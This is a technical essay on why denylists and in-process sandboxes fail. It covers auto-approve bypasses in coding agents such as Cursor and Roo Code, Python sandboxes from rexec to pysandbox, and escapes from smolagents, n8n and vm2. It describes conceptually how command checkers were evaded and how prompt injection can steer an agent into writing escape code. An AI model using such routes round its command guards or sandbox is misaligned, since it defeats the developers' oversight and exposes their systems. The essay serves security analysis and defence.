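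Two more flaws followed in September 2026. In one, the parser and the shell used different rules for where a comment began. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* classifies it as an "Interpretation Conflict". In the other, the parser's table of symbols that join commands was missing one. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-82536* (2026) classifies it as an "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", the standard category for protections that rely on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. The missing entry was in the software that read the user's denylist, so even a perfect denylist would not have fixed it.

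*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an overview in German, describes five advisories about other products that appeared the next month, between 13 and 16 October 2026. Two concern the approval of commands, and both flaws scored 8.8, or High. In Mistral Vibe, the checker detected a permitted command but missed another that emerged only when the shell processed the line. Mistral had fixed this in version 2.25.4, a month before the advisory. In Roo Code, the checker misread an instruction about redirecting output and so approved a forbidden command. The maintainers archived Roo Code in May 2026, so no fix is coming, and Cornelißen advises its users to switch to another agent.

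According to Cornelißen, the agent in all five advisories checks something other than what eventually runs. That describes Mistral Vibe and Roo Code well. It also roughly fits the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which passed on a session identifier without checking whether it contained extra instructions for the program receiving it. Anthropic fixed that in July. But JetBrains' Junie CLI and Z.ai's ZCode trusted settings that came with someone else's project. As Cornelißen also points out, there was no approval step to bypass, so a better parser would not have helped either tool. JetBrains has fixed Junie, but the status of ZCode is unclear.

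In a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, command guards failed in 10 of 11 open-source agents. Security advisories can't show how common the problem is because they are issued only for checkers that fail.

### Why users wanted the denylist back

When Cursor removed its denylist, users lost a simple way to let the agent run nearly every command while blocking a few. In the forum thread *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, one user wanted safe commands to run automatically and risky ones to require permission every time. Another reported that the agent had deleted project files while running in the sandbox, and that Cursor offered no way to undo the deletion.

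The agent has to be able to change the project folder to do its work, so the sandbox also lets it damage the folder. In *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a user complained about this risk to the project's local history, which an agent can ruin without network access.

*Huge fan of "allowlist" terminal (NOT sandbox!)*, the most detailed request, proposes keeping an allowlist for routine commands, with a prompt for anything else, and adding a list of commands the agent should never run, such as pushing commits to a shared repository. Cursor would refuse any line containing a forbidden command and tell the model why, so that the model could try another approach or ask for instructions. The user had already written most of these restrictions as plain-language rules, but complained that the models often ignored them.

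These users mostly want to prevent accidents. They know which few actions they want to block, and approving a stream of harmless commands is a lot of work just to block those few. A second list would still need a parser that finds a forbidden command anywhere in a line, so it would have all the difficulties of the old one. But a parser that handles the common ways of writing these commands would prevent many of the accidents the users describe.

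Cursor has restored much of this under other names. A separate setting stops the agent from deleting files automatically. Auto-review accepts plain-English instructions about actions it should lean towards blocking. Version 1.7 introduced hooks, scripts that a team can run at set points in the agent's work, for instance to block a command before it reaches the terminal.

Cursor's documentation overstates the protection hooks provide. *LLM Safety and Controls* counts them among its "hard boundaries" and recommends combining them with the allowlist, which it says isn't a boundary. Yet its example hook searches the command's text for a forbidden program's name, much as a denylist does. A team could write a more thorough hook, but one that only searches text can also miss a command written in another form.

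### What each use assumes

As a guard against accidents, a denylist relies on the agent usually writing commands in a common form and accepting a refusal. Tumeden's case shows that an agent can write a command in another form even without an attacker. Whether the agent accepts a refusal depends partly on the message it receives. Cursor's example hook tells the agent which tool to use instead, and an agent with an approved way to finish the task has less reason to look for an unapproved one.

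Developers can also use a denylist to tell the agent what they want, provided the agent reads the list and tries to cooperate, as agents often did in the experiments by Qu and colleagues. Plain language is often better for this than command patterns. An instruction to seek approval before changing a company's servers covers tools that nobody thought to list. But the instruction has to be interpreted, and Cursor warns that its classifier can block safe actions and allow unsafe ones. An agent that is following an attacker's hidden instructions may also give little weight to the developer's wishes.

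A team can also use a list of forbidden commands to trigger alerts, and Cursor offers hooks for auditing as well as blocking. This works only if the agent tries a listed command at least once and somebody reads the alerts. An attacker who knows the list can avoid those commands, so the absence of alerts is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Finally, a denylist can be a second layer on top of a sandbox. The developer assumes that the sandbox will contain a determined agent and uses the list only to block harmful operations that the sandbox permits, such as deleting project files. Similarly, *Sandboxing*, from the documentation for the code editor Zed, describes permission rules as having limited use when an agent runs complicated scripts, but Zed lets users combine them with a sandbox.

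Cursor's old denylist operated without a sandbox, so any command it missed ran with the developer's full access. Cursor removed it in 2025, which was reasonable, particularly as users might have mistaken it for a security control. A short denylist would be safer in Cursor today because a command it missed would normally still run in the sandbox or go to the classifier. The exception is Run Everything mode, which uses neither.

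## pysandbox: three years of blocking Python features

Cursor's lists failed partly because the checker and the shell could parse the same line differently. Rules inside a programming language's interpreter avoid that problem because the interpreter carries out the operations itself. Several Python developers have tried to contain untrusted code with such rules. The best-documented attempt is pysandbox, which Victor Stinner released in 2010 and patched for three years. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) says he gave it up because the sandbox relied on far too much code being correct and its protections had made Python nearly unusable.

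### Python's own restricted mode

Python once came with a restricted mode for running untrusted code. *Restricted Execution*, part of Python's official documentation, describes a trusted supervisor that sets up a "padded cell" and runs the untrusted code inside it. The code called functions by their usual names, but the supervisor could replace them with safer versions, such as a file-opening function that didn't allow writing. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the mode to run small programs from web pages.

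The rexec module, or library, set up a restricted environment for untrusted code, and the Bastion module hid chosen attributes, which are the named parts of an object. According to the rexec documentation, untrusted code could import only the 18 built-in modules on an allowlist. For built-in functions, rexec used a denylist of just three, because "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless". In the documentation, the developers promised to add any dangerous new function to the denylist.

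By August 2002, Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, was advising people not to trust rexec. His *Security hole in rexec?* (2002) discusses a hole that let restricted code tamper with the table where Python looks up its built-in functions.

Python 2.2 did more damage by introducing a new kind of class, a template from which a program makes objects. If the supervisor passed such a class to restricted code, that code could modify it. The restrictions had not changed with the language. One developer argued that changes this large would be rare, but van Rossum (2002) replied in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?* that "Every change is a potential security hole". He also doubted that Python would ever evolve slowly enough for security fixes to keep up.

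*Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (January 2003) announced that the next releases would disable both modules because the developers didn't have the resources to repair them. PostgreSQL, a database, let its users run Python under rexec. Its developers would now have to class Python as an untrusted language, which only administrators could use. Brett Cannon deleted both modules in 2007 from the branch that became Python 3. He had drafted a replacement the year before, hoping to run Python in Firefox, but the project turned into a new system for importing modules.

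### Why trusted and untrusted code are hard to separate

Restricted mode ran trusted and untrusted code in one process, with a shared interpreter and memory. Python also has unusually strong introspection. A program can look up the type of any object, and examine that type as an object too. A function keeps a link to the names it can see, because it needs them when it runs. An error carries a record of the calls in progress, to help programmers find the cause. Debuggers and test runners depend on these links, so Python can't simply remove them.

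A sandbox's author therefore has to think about everything the untrusted code can reach, however indirectly. Let S be the objects that the code starts with, and let X be the objects that would let it do harm, such as a function that opens files. Write Reach(S) for all the objects it can get to by following links that the sandbox permits. The sandbox needs

Reach(S) ∩ X = ∅

Hiding an attribute removes one kind of link between objects, but code may still reach the same dangerous object through other links, and a new version of Python may add more. Even cutting off every dangerous object isn't quite enough, because a permitted function can do something harmful on the code's behalf or disclose a secret in its output.

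### Tav's safelite.py

In February 2009 a developer called Tav tried to revive restricted mode. Van Rossum (2009) told the other developers that Tav believed only three attributes leaked and had proposed a six-line patch to hide them. Tav then built the idea into a sandbox called safelite.py and challenged people to break it.

Stinner broke it the same day. *Challenge* (tav, 2009) reports that Stinner used the built-in function that reloads a module. The function was one of three on rexec's denylist, so Python's developers had recognised the danger years earlier, but the new sandbox left it available. Tav posted an updated version, and other people found more holes, some in the records of calls in progress. Tav added those records to the attributes that needed hiding, and the patch grew to seven lines.

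Tav was encouraged that each hole had been so easy to fix. In *Python jail*, Stinner objected that Tav had hidden some "evil" features and hoped the rest were safe. Stinner wanted to start with nothing and add functions one at a time. He also asked why Tav had allowed the compile function, which turns text into runnable code. Tav agreed that an allowlist was better and said safelite.py was only meant to test whether the list of hidden attributes was complete.

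### The patches to pysandbox

Stinner took over Tav's idea and published pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. He only partly followed his own advice. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) describes an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for attributes. Untrusted code started with an almost empty set of names, could import only approved modules and accessed trusted objects through read-only stand-ins. Starting from nothing is much harder with attributes, because objects come with them already attached, so Stinner hid the ones he knew to be dangerous.

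A few months before the release, Stinner (2010) wrote in *Challenge* that an exhaustive denylist was too hard to write and that complete safety required a sandbox between Python and the operating system. He meant pysandbox mainly to protect a program's objects from untrusted code running beside them, which an operating-system sandbox can't do.

To test pysandbox, Stinner ran a bot on a French Python chat channel. The bot executed whatever visitors typed, and most of them used it to try to escape the sandbox. The first escape came three months after the release. Untrusted code could change the table of built-in functions, the same weak point that rexec had, and so interfere with the sandbox's own functions. Stinner wanted to make the table read-only, but CPython, the standard implementation of Python, required it to be an ordinary dictionary, Python's general-purpose lookup table. He therefore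 blocked common ways of removing entries from dictionaries. Almost immediately, someone found another dictionary operation that could change the table, and he blocked that too.

Seven months later, Stinner removed the time limit, which couldn't interrupt long calculations in Python's C code. He hid an attribute that could be used to crash the interpreter, but had to leave it visible in Python 2.5 because of a different bug. He also hid the default values of functions, although nobody had shown that code could use them to escape.

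In autumn 2013 a security contest used pysandbox as a target, and contestants found two holes within a day. One was in the compile function, whose error messages could reveal the contents of files the code had no permission to read. The other was in an error-handling feature that gave untrusted code the record of calls in progress, which it could use to reach the trusted side. In version 1.5.1 Stinner disabled the compile function by default and blocked the relevant parts of the record.

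These two holes came from different lists. The attribute denylist missed part of the call record, which is the usual way denylists fail. The compile function must have been on the allowlist, since untrusted code could use it by default. Stinner had criticised Tav for leaving the same function available in 2009. An allowlist doesn't help if its author permits something without working out its full effects.

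Stinner then began moving untrusted code into a separate process, which made it easier to limit memory and time and kept a crash from taking down the whole application. But the trusted program had to convert each object into plain data before sending it to that process. In November 2013 he stopped working on pysandbox and published his conclusions. Van Rossum thanked him for a "courageous step" and said that negative results need publishing too.

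### How much code had to be right

Stinner's first conclusion was that pysandbox's trusted base, the code that has to be correct for its protection to hold, was too large for anyone to review carefully enough. A single bug could allow an escape, and the trusted base was the whole of CPython, where just two source directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C. *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* (Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues, 2010) had identified a single large trusted base as a weakness of existing sandbox designs.

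A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that bugs which allow an escape occur at random, once in every 100,000 lines. This rate is invented. The probability that L lines contain none is

e^(−L/100,000)

This is about 0.28 for 126,000 lines and about 0.95 for a 5,000-line program. The figures are only an illustration, because real bugs cluster and sandboxed code can't reach every line of the interpreter.

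The line count doesn't explain the four escapes Stinner describes, because none of them seems to have needed a mistake in the C code. Dictionaries, error messages and call records all worked as their designers intended. He missed the escapes because Python has so many features and so many links between them. He calls the compile hole "the proof" that a sandbox inside CPython is impossible, but it is only one example, and removing one function closed it.

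Steven D'Aprano made a better objection in 2016, when Stinner used the same argument against another sandbox. Stinner had said that Python's string type alone rests on about 20,000 lines of C. In *Challenge*, D'Aprano (2016) replied that untrusted code can't call arbitrary lines of C, only 44 ordinary string methods. He argued that a reviewer could check what each method returns and block those that give access to anything dangerous. A method's internal workings wouldn't matter if it returned only a harmless string.

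This would be a far smaller job than reading 20,000 lines, but it could miss holes like the one in compile, which leaked file contents through an error message. A reviewer who looked only at successful results would have passed that function, so the reviewer would have to check everything each method can disclose or change, including when it fails. D'Aprano also conceded that a bug in the C code might let an attacker crash the interpreter or take control of it, and reviewing return values would not find such a bug. So Stinner was right to argue against trusting CPython as the only barrier, even though his own escapes mostly illustrate a different problem.

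### What the protections cost

Stinner also concluded that pysandbox had become useless in practice. He wrote that it couldn't be used for anything more complex than simple arithmetic. Sandboxed programs couldn't perform basic operations such as deleting a dictionary entry, and the trusted program couldn't pass arbitrary objects into the sandbox. Users couldn't switch off an inconvenient protection either, because the sandbox needed all of them.

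That is somewhat exaggerated. The README for vstinner's *pysandbox* says programs could still add and delete dictionary entries with the normal notation, although not with the corresponding methods. It also lists optional modules for mathematics, dates and text searches. Pysandbox was evidently good enough for a chat bot that ran short examples. But several companies had asked Stinner about using it in their web applications, where untrusted code would need to work with the application's own objects, and the restrictions were a serious obstacle for them.

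Steve Dower (2018) later wrote in *PEP 578*, a design document for Python, that every past attempt to sandbox CPython had failed. He explained that safety and usefulness conflict because a sandbox has to keep untrusted code away from functions that Python itself needs. For example, Python can't import modules from source code without the ability to compile text, but if that ability stays anywhere in the process, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

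This matters for a coding agent because test runners and development tools use introspection constantly. An interpreter that hid all introspection might protect the password file in the failing-test example, but it probably couldn't run the test suite. Developers have still built newer sandboxes of this type for Python code written by AI models.

Dower's proposal added audit hooks, which report sensitive operations to a monitoring program instead of preventing them. In the terms used earlier, they are an alarm, not a boundary. vstinner (2021) reports that a security contest built a sandbox from audit hooks even though their design explicitly excluded that use, and that Python's security team then received several reports of problems with the sandbox.

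### The 2016 attempt

Jon Ribbens wrote the sandbox that D'Aprano defended. In *Challenge*, Ribbens (2016) proposed checking a program's structure before running it. Private names in Python start with an underscore by convention, as do most of the attributes used for introspection. Ribbens refused to run any program that mentioned such a name. He also banned two attributes that don't start with an underscore, withheld ten built-in functions and at first allowed no imports.

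Other developers found two holes in about 90 minutes. The first was that a function that runs text as code could restore the full set of built-in functions, so Ribbens restricted how programs could call it. The second came from Python 3.5, which Ribbens hadn't used yet. A new feature in that version exposed the record of calls in progress under an unfamiliar name, and he added two more names to the list of forbidden attributes.

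Stinner told Ribbens not to waste his time, because Stinner had also started by adding more and more things to a denylist. Ribbens answered that he was doing the opposite, starting small and adding features. Nikolaus Rath pointed out that Ribbens had just extended a list of disallowed attributes. Both descriptions were partly right, since Ribbens's sandbox, like pysandbox, used an allowlist for functions and a denylist for attributes. The denylist began with two names beyond the underscore rule, and one version of the code has 11.

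By 12 April, four days after the challenge began, Ribbens said that nobody had found any more holes in the original features after the first couple. Stinner replied with a new escape, but it relied on a library module, and the original version had allowed no imports, so it doesn't clearly refute Ribbens's claim. It does suggest that the sandbox became less safe as it became more useful. Angelico (2016) made a similar point in *Challenge*, saying that a calculator for numerical expressions wouldn't be too hard to secure, and that the difficulty depends on how much more people want it to do.

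Maciej Fijalkowski objected that repeatedly breaking and patching a sandbox doesn't make it secure. Ribbens denied assuming that it would. He wanted to know whether any useful part of Python could be made safe, and he observed that nobody could prove JavaScript's sandboxes secure either. D'Aprano thought Ribbens should be free to find out, as Stinner had, and that new ways of breaking out would at least be interesting. Those are good reasons to do the experiment, but they don't justify relying on the result. Ribbens seems to have agreed, since he said he might trust a restricted Python running inside an operating-system sandbox.

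### The PyPy sandbox

When pysandbox's code became read-only in August 2019, its README told users to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite". PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, already had a way of doing this. According to PyPy's documentation, a trusted program starts a special version of the interpreter in a separate process. The interpreter sends every request to open a file or contact the network to the trusted program instead of carrying it out itself, then waits for the answer. The trusted program can carry out the request, refuse it or make up a reply. In PyPy's demonstration, the sandboxed program is given an invented set of folders, and its open files are only entries in the trusted program's records.

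Introspection does little harm in this design. Untrusted code can examine every object in its process, but none of them is a function that opens a real file. In the notation above, X is empty for files and the network, so it no longer matters how much the code can reach. The sandbox can therefore leave the language unrestricted and limit only the code's effects on the outside world. In the failing-test example, the controller could give the code access to the source and test folders but not the password file.

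In 2013 D'Aprano asked whether it would be worth designing a Python compiler with sandboxing in mind, and Fijalkowski replied that the PyPy sandbox already provided both security and "a full python". But according to the documentation, most of the built-in modules written in compiled code weren't enabled, and some unsupported operations stopped the program. A real test suite might well not have run. The documentation also describes the library that connected the sandbox to an ordinary Python program as experimental and unpolished, and the original version of the sandbox is now unmaintained.

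The design still has a trusted base, though a smaller one. It includes the controller and the tools that generate PyPy's C code, which have to prevent memory errors that an attacker could exploit. Stinner noticed in 2011 that a hole in the controller would be as serious as one in pysandbox, but thought a simpler program would probably have fewer holes.

Somebody also has to decide what the controller should allow. Coghlan (2014) wrote in *Reviving restricted mode?* that a sandbox which denies everything is relatively easy to build but relatively useless. Permitting only some activities is harder, because a program can often turn a little access into more than anyone intended. *Sandbox 2* (Rigo, 2019) announced a rewritten version whose controller answers requests much as an operating system's kernel does. Rigo acknowledged that this made the controller more flexible but also gave it more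 responsibility. His version had no limits of its own on memory or processor time, and he recommended using the operating system's tools for those.

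## Restricted Python in smolagents and n8n

Two products in current use run Python behind restrictions much like those in pysandbox. Hugging Face's smolagents is an open-source framework for building AI agents that act by writing Python code. n8n is a workflow automation tool whose users connect ready-made steps. One of these steps, the Code node, runs Python or JavaScript that the user has written. Researchers have repeatedly escaped the restrictions in both products. The n8n escapes are especially informative because n8n can run the same restricted code either beside its main program or in a separate container, and its advisories describe what an attacker can reach after escaping in each case.

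### Checking the syntax tree

Before running a program, Python parses its text into a syntax tree, where each node stands for one operation, such as importing a module or reading an attribute. A sandbox can examine this tree and refuse a program that contains a forbidden operation. A sandbox that uses Python's own parser avoids the mismatch that defeated Cursor's checker.

But the tree contains only what the programmer wrote. If a program puts a name together while it runs, the tree shows the pieces of text and the operation that joins them, but not the name. The tree also doesn't show which object a variable will refer to when the program uses it.

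The local interpreter in smolagents avoids some of these problems by running the program itself. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the documentation for version 1.13.0, it goes through the syntax tree and carries out each operation under its own rules. It refuses any operation that its developers haven't defined and any import that isn't on an allowlist, which by default held 11 modules, mostly for mathematics, dates and text. It also limits the number of operations so that a program can't loop forever. Because the interpreter handles each value as the program produces it, it can check values as well as names. Hugging Face added a check on every returned value to block dangerous functions and modules, and another check for "dunder" attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores.

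n8n also checks the syntax tree, and n8n's *Task runners* describes its other restrictions. Users can't import any module unless an administrator has put it on an allowlist. For built-in functions n8n uses a denylist, as rexec did, but a longer one with 18 names. It covers functions that open files, turn text into code or inspect objects, including the compile function that leaked file contents from pysandbox. An administrator can also empty the list.

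### Two escapes from smolagents

The first smolagents escape used modules and functions on the interpreter's allowlist. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, published on 27 July 2025, attackers could use them to bypass the interpreter's checks in version 1.14.0 and run any code on the host. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0.

When the agent's code calls a function from a permitted module, that function runs as ordinary Python, and the interpreter doesn't control each of its operations. The module also holds references to other modules it needs. Hugging Face had already warned that some innocuous-looking packages give access to harmful ones. So if A is the set of permitted modules, whoever writes the list has to be sure that everything in Reach(A), in the notation used for pysandbox, is safe, which is much harder than checking 11 names.

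The second escape was closer to an ordinary denylist failure. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), published on 3 September, attributes it to incomplete checking of dunder attributes and lists its severity as 7.6 out of 10. An attacker would first have needed to use prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.21.0.

Vulnerability databases give the July flaw different severity scores. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) scores it 10, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) 9.9 and OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) 7.6. The 9.9 and 7.6 scores assume the same amount of damage to data and services, but differ on whether a user has to do something first and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. The second difference is largely about whether the interpreter was a security boundary, because damage counts as spreading only if the code crosses one. NVD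 describes the interpreter as a "core security boundary", while Hugging Face's documentation had called it a first layer, "certainly not watertight, as no local python sandbox can really be".

Even when the interpreter works correctly, a developer can permit too much. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654*, if the developer allows a common library for making web requests, the interpreter doesn't restrict which addresses the code can contact through it. Miggo calls this a design weakness. Hugging Face's documentation gives a similar example, in which an agent allowed to use an image library fills the disk with thousands of pictures. Limits on network access and disk space, enforced outside the interpreter, would cover both cases, whichever library the code used.

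### The bridge out of WebAssembly

Before version 2.0, n8n ran Python in Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly programs run inside an engine, with their own memory, and can affect the outside world only through functions that the host program supplies. This sounds like the PyPy sandbox, but n8n's changelog *1.93.0 (2025-05-12)* (2025) includes a change to "sandbox" Pyodide, so the developers evidently thought it needed more protection.

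Seven months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) reported that a user who could edit workflows could run commands on the host "using the same privileges as the n8n process". According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025), the flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 until 2.0.0.

The engine isolated Python's memory, but Pyodide was designed to let Python and JavaScript work together. Pyodide's *Python API* explains that Python code can by default import the global JavaScript scope, which contains the objects available to the surrounding JavaScript program. In a browser, that program is a web page, and the browser blocks its access to most of the computer. But n8n used Node.js, which runs JavaScript on a server and can give it access to files, processes and environment variables. Untrusted Python that reached the JavaScript side could therefore reach the server.

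Developers relied on restrictions inside Python to keep it away from that bridge, so they again had to list every route. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that researchers at the security firm Cyera found the same gap in seven products, including n8n, where the restrictions missed a standard Python module that provided another way across. The WebAssembly engine did not block it because the host had made those functions available. Developers can instead use a capability-based design, in which interfaces give WebAssembly code only specific resources.

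The researchers also escaped from a Pyodide option in smolagents, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-10613 with a score of 8.3. The option ran in Deno, a JavaScript runtime that can limit access to files and the network, so the damage would have depended on which permissions the developer had granted. Hugging Face still offered the option in *smolagents 1.25.0*, but its *Python code executors* reference for version 1.26.0 no longer lists it. Maintainers of some of the other products replied that whoever deployed their software was responsible for isolation.

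### Six flaws in n8n's replacement

n8n removed Pyodide in version 2.0, according to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*. Python code now runs as ordinary Python in a task runner, a separate process that receives code from n8n and sends back the result. n8n also blocked the Code node's access to environment variables by default, since these often contain passwords. In its advisory, which Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* reproduces, the company called the new runner "a more secure isolation model".

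By January, the new runner also had a known escape. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail*, the restrictions did not cover string formatting and exception handling. Both are everyday features of Python, and people had already used exception handling to help them escape from pysandbox in 2013. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-0863* rates the flaw 8.5, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) lists fixes for three release lines.

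Two more followed in February. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) classifies the first only as a failure of a protection mechanism. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* attributes the second to a sandbox that hadn't sufficiently restricted certain built-in objects.

The next two records are less specific about the cause. NVD's *CVE-2026-42234 Detail* (2026) classifies its flaw as code injection, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) classifies its flaw as poor input validation. The last record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56777* (2026), describes a flaw that let a program get past the syntax-tree check and reach the names used by the task runner's own code. VulnCheck's *n8n* classifies this flaw as an "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", the same category as one of the Roo Code flaws.

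The records below use two versions of the standard severity scale, CVSS 3 and CVSS 4, which both run to 10.

| n8n flaw | Published | CVSS 3 | CVSS 4 | What the check had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68668 | 26 Dec 2025 | 9.9 | – | A module leading to the JavaScript host |
| CVE-2026-0863 | 18 Jan 2026 | 8.5 | – | String formatting and exception handling |
| CVE-2026-25115 | 4 Feb 2026 | 9.9 | – | Not specified |
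| CVE-2026-27494 | 25 Feb 2026 | – | 7.1 | Certain built-in objects |
| CVE-2026-42234 | 4 May 2026 | – | 7.1 | Not specified |
| CVE-2026-49444 | 23 Jun 2026 | 8.5 | 7.1 | Some form of input, not specified |
| CVE-2026-56777 | 30 Jun 2026 | 5.0 | 5.3 | An entry in a list of forbidden inputs |

n8n released a fix for every one. The scores seem to fall during 2026, but part of the drop comes from the change of scale, as the two scores for CVE-2026-49444 show. The last flaw really was milder. It could expose the runner's environment variables only if an administrator had changed the default setting that blocks access to them.

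All seven attacks required a logged-in n8n user, and most also required permission to edit workflows. These requirements would protect a coding agent much less, because the agent already has permission to write code and a prompt injection can influence what it writes.

### One escape, two outcomes

n8n's *Set up task runners* describes two modes for a task runner. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under the same user account as n8n. In external mode, a separate launcher starts the runner in a sidecar container alongside the n8n container. The first three advisories about the new runner compare what the same escape could do in each mode.

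NVD warns that the January flaw could lead to "a full n8n instance takeover" in internal mode. In external mode, the attacker's code runs in the sidecar, which "significantly reduces the vulnerability impact". For CVE-2026-25115, GitLab's copy of the advisory describes the external escape as "limited to the sidecar container with lower risk for lateral movement" to other systems, with a rating that should drop from critical to high. CVE-2026-27494 could lead to "full compromise of the n8n host" in internal mode, while in external mode an attacker might be able to read or interfere with other tasks on the same runner.

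Comparing the two modes is close to a natural experiment, because the flaw is the same and only the runner's surroundings change. The outcomes are estimates of what an attacker could do, not observations of real attacks. In internal mode, code that escapes the restrictions automatically has the permissions of n8n's account, which can read the stored credentials. In external mode, the code can still reach every object in its process, but the credentials are in another container.

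An escape can still do harm there. By default, a runner accepts up to five Python tasks at once, so one user's code might access data from another user's workflow. The attacker could also use any secrets an administrator has passed into the container.

Moving from Pyodide to ordinary Python therefore did little by itself to contain an escape. In the new runner's internal mode, only the language restrictions separated the code from n8n's account, and researchers bypassed them three times in about six weeks. According to n8n's notes for version 2.0, the Python node works only in external mode, but according to the February advisory for CVE-2026-27494, internal mode is the default and exposes the host.

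### What the developers now recommend

Hugging Face has become more direct about the limits of its local interpreter. An early version of its *Secure code execution* described the interpreter as "designed for security", though not completely secure. The current reference, *Python code executors*, states that it "is not a security sandbox" and tells developers to run untrusted code in a remote executor. The options are Docker containers and the sandbox services Blaxel, E2B and Modal.

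Remote execution makes some agents harder to build. In smolagents 1.13.0, the simplest setup kept the developer's credentials out of the sandbox, but an agent's code couldn't call other agents, because those agents needed the credentials to contact a model. Hugging Face's solution was to run the whole system inside the sandbox and pass in an access token. The generated code could presumably read that token, so the developer had to give up some isolation to let agents call each other.

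The program outside the sandbox also has to accept results from inside it. By default, smolagents exchanges only JSON, a plain data format. Developers can enable pickle, an older Python format, for objects that JSON can't represent, but loading a pickle can run arbitrary code. Hugging Face warns against enabling it unless the developer fully trusts the remote environment, because escaped code on the remote machine could use a pickle to run code on the host.

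n8n now calls internal mode "insecure by design" and recommends external mode for production and for any installation with sensitive data. n8n's *Harden task runners* suggests further limits on the container, such as an unprivileged account and a read-only filesystem. It also recommends a rule that stops the runner from reading two kinds of system file that may expose secrets. That rule is a tiny denylist, but it is a reasonable one, since it adds protection to a container that doesn't depend on it. The page still describes Code node executions as "secure", which is hard to reconcile with the warnings elsewhere in n8n's documentation.

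n8n plans to remove internal mode in a future version. According to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, version 3.0, now in early access, requires people who host n8n themselves to use Docker. That should make it easier to add a second container, but it doesn't add one automatically. Internal mode is still the default, so an administrator who never chooses a mode gets a warning in the startup log and no separate container for the code.

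## vm2: a JavaScript sandbox that keeps being escaped

vm2 is an open-source library that does for JavaScript roughly what pysandbox did for Python. Developers whose applications run on Node.js can use it to run somebody else's code, such as a plugin, inside the application. Its creator, Patrik Simek, gave up on it in 2023 because Node.js had become too complicated to keep up with, then revived it in 2025. By early December 2026 it had accumulated more than 50 new security advisories that year. Many of them describe a denylist that missed part of Node.js, or an allowlist entry that gave away much more than the developer probably intended.

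### Two programs in one process

vm2 runs untrusted code in the same process as the application, according to its README. Node.js has a built-in module that can give code a separate set of JavaScript's standard objects, but the code can easily reach the application by following links between objects. vm2 builds on that module and adds proxies, which are objects that intercept every attempt to read, change or call the object behind them.

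Suppose an application gives a plugin a function for looking up a customer's name. vm2 hands the plugin a proxy instead of the function itself. When the plugin calls the proxy, vm2 wraps the plugin's arguments in proxies, calls the real function and wraps any object that comes back. If the function throws an error, vm2 has to wrap that too, because an error object has links to the application's side. vm2 has to wrap every object that crosses in either direction. A single unwrapped object may be enough for an escape, since the plugin can follow its links to other objects.

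vm2 comes in two versions. The simpler one, VM, gives the code little more than the language's standard objects. NodeVM also lets it load modules, including the ones built into Node.js for handling files, contacting other machines and starting programs. By default NodeVM permits no built-in modules, and the developer supplies an allowlist. But the developer can also permit nearly all of them with a wildcard and exclude a few by name, which turns the allowlist into a denylist. vm2 has a denylist of its own as well, for modules that its maintainers consider too dangerous to load even if the developer permits them.

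### The end of the project and its revival

People had found ways to escape vm2 long before 2023. In February 2021, a GitHub user called Cris listed eight earlier escapes and asked the project to publish advisories so users would know when they were installing a vulnerable version.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's 20 April alert, *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023), warned of two more escapes, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The maintainers had already released fixes. According to vm2's *Releases*, version 3.9.18 then fixed two more problems, one of which leaked an object from the application through a proxy.

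Simek ended the project that July. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports that someone had recently found another critical flaw and that nobody fixed it. Simek said he could no longer manage the growing complexity of Node.js, and recommended a different library, isolated-vm. A notice on the download page, npm's *vm2*, warned that the library contained critical security issues and "should not be used for production!"

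In late October 2025, Simek resumed work on vm2 under the title "Resurrection" and moved it to version 3.10. heise found no explanation of why he had changed his mind.

The first critical flaw of the new series came in January 2026, again with a score of 9.8. It involved promises, objects that stand for a result a program doesn't have yet. A program attaches functions to a promise, and JavaScript runs them when the result arrives. vm2 filtered what those functions received if the promise was vm2's own kind, but not if it was the standard kind. The maintainers added the missing filter in version 3.10.2 and soon released version 3.10.3 with more fixes against escapes.

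In May, advisories began arriving in batches. GitLab's database gained at least eight in five days, from *CVE-2026-24118* (2026) on 4 May to *CVE-2026-44009* (2026) on 8 May. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051890* (2026), a bulletin dated 18 May, covers ten vulnerabilities, and GitLab published three more advisories on 29 May. By the end of September, the maintainers had reached version 3.12.2, and people were still finding vulnerabilities.

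### At least 53 advisories in a year

As of 6 December 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists at least 53 advisories for 2026, an average of more than one a week. It lists none for 2024 or 2025, when the project was abandoned. vm2 was no safer in those years, because it had known vulnerabilities that nobody was fixing, but people had little reason to report new ones. The 2026 total therefore partly reflects how hard people were looking.

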